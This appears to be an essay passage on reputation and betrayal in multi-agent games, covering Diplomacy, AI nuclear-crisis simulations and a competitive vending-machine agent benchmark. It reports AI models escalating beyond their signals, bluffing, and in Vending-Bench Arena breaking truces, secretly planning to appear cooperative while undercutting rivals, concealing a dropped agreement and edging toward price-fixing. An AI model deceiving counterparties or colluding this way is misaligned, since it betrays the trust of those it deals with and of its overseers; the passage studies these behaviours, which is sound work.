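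In Diplomacy, punishing a betrayal is less certain to benefit the punisher later. If Italy sends its armies to punish Austria, France may take the undefended Italian centres before Italy's reputation for retaliating has deterred anyone. Near the end of the game, Italy has few future attacks left to deter, and if nobody remembers its behaviour in the next game, punishing a betrayal that late is almost pure loss. DeepMind's Sanctioning Agents punished betrayals regardless, because their designers had built them to.

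Two players with reputations to protect can also keep each other fighting. Kreps and Wilson consider a case in which a chain store and its rival each suspect that the other might be the kind that never gives in. Both keep fighting in the hope that the other will yield first, even though this almost certainly means short-run losses for both.

### A crisis simulation with a long memory for betrayal

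In the simulated nuclear crises of Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, each model had a record of its rival's behaviour and could compare what the rival had publicly signalled with what it then did. Older turns faded from this record, but actions that went far beyond the rival's signals stayed prominent however long ago they happened, so the victim of a betrayal had an unusually lasting record of it.

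The models also rated each other's credibility:

| | Actions that matched signals | Rated highly credible | Rated not credible | Wins against the other two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72–75% | 51% | 8% | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72–75% | 52% | 9% | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21% | 21% | 4 of 12 |

Gemini, the least trusted model, won the fewest games. Its reputation might have hurt it, but it was also erratic in general, and each model played only twelve games against the others. Gemini still won three of its six games against GPT-5.2, which had a much better reputation. Each game had only two players, so a distrusted player had no allies to lose and could suffer only if its opponent became more cautious.

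Claude's mild actions matched its signals 84% of the time. In the middle of the escalation scale, 70% of its actions went further than it had signalled, and at the top of the scale 60% did. Its opponents could see this pattern but never adjusted to it. They kept rating Claude highly, probably because its many reliable signals outweighed the unreliable ones, even though those mattered most.

A Diplomacy player could misjudge another player by looking only at how often they break promises. If France has kept twenty promises about minor moves, its rate of broken promises is low, but Germany still doesn't know what France will do when Munich is empty. Germany should look at what France did when it had something to gain by cheating. A tournament's average rate of broken promises has the same weakness, because it also counts promises that players had little reason to break.

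GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude kept going beyond its signals, but mistook this strategy for incompetence, attributing it to "poor self-calibration". A betrayer in Diplomacy could easily benefit from the same mistake, because models do bungle orders there.

GPT-5.2's results illustrate the difference between honesty and retaliation. Its opponents rated it highest for following through on its stated aims, but it reliably held back. It lost all four of its no-deadline games against the other models, despite having the stronger nuclear force. Payne interprets this as opponents escalating because they trusted GPT-5.2 not to respond.

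GPT-5.2 wasn't perfectly honest, though. It sometimes signalled more force than it used, and Claude concluded that it was a bluffer. Unlike a false promise of peace, these empty threats did its opponents no harm, but they taught them to ignore its warnings. In games with a deadline, that helped GPT-5.2. On the final turn of one such game, Gemini predicted only a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it did. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign, which a simulated accident then turned into all-out war.

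Willingness to escalate did not reliably deter opponents, who backed down after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions for which the next move could be observed. The few threats that worked tended to come from a model that had already carried one out, which fits the idea that a player earns a reputation for toughness by accepting losses to show it.

In the one game between two copies of Claude, nuclear weapons were in use by turn 4 and the game ended by turn 7. One copy reasoned that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see" that pressure worked. There were no other players, although the scenario described other powers watching. A language model may therefore give something up to protect a reputation that can't benefit it. If so, clearing the models' memories between Diplomacy games removes the reward for a good reputation but may not stop models from acting as though they had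 a reputation to protect.

### Broken truces between vending machines

In July 2026, Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, ran a business simulation with three players. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the company's usual test, in which a single agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents sell at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which models they were, because the rivals had human pseudonyms.

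One headline had Claude Opus 5 colluding with its rivals to win. But according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, the model's record balance of about $11,182 came from the solo test, where it had no competitors to collude with or betray. In the competitive version it came a close second:

| | Final balance | Broken truces |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | 11 |
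| Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | 1 |

The count of broken truces covers all six competitive runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 therefore broke about two per run.

At least one of Opus 5's offers was clearly a lie. During a round of price cuts, it proposed a truce while planning in its private notes to appear cooperative and keep undercutting its rivals on the most profitable products. It also dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't mention this for a week, while both competitors undercut Kimi's prices. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too, proposing that nobody sell a certain drink for less than $2.15 and then pricing its own at $2.14.

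The rivals reacted to bad behaviour. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation and matched its price cuts, and Sol asked the simulation's management to penalise Opus 5. Management never intervened in any dispute, so the agents could only punish each other in much the same way as the chain store, with a price war that also costs the player who starts it.

These results don't show that Opus 5's record of breaking truces hurt it, or that breaking them helped. It finished about 5% behind Sol, which broke far fewer, but its result was more than twice that of Kimi, which broke the fewest. The three models also differ in business skill. It would help to know how many truces each model made, and whether rivals became less willing to deal with Opus 5 after a breach. Opus 5 broke only about two truces per run, so rivals may rarely have trusted it again.

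Some of these truces were also agreements to fix prices, so breaking one could benefit customers, and a low count of broken truces here isn't necessarily a sign of good conduct. Still, an honest business would decline such a deal openly instead of accepting it and cheating. Opus 5 turned down one proposed price floor because it might violate the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law, though TechRepublic reports that it later moved towards similar schemes.

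The pseudonyms prevented rivals from linking Opus 5 to any reputation it had earned elsewhere. According to TechFeed, Anthropic reported the day after the July round that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. If later rounds revealed Opus 5's identity, a rival with information about this report might be more likely to accept a truce with it.
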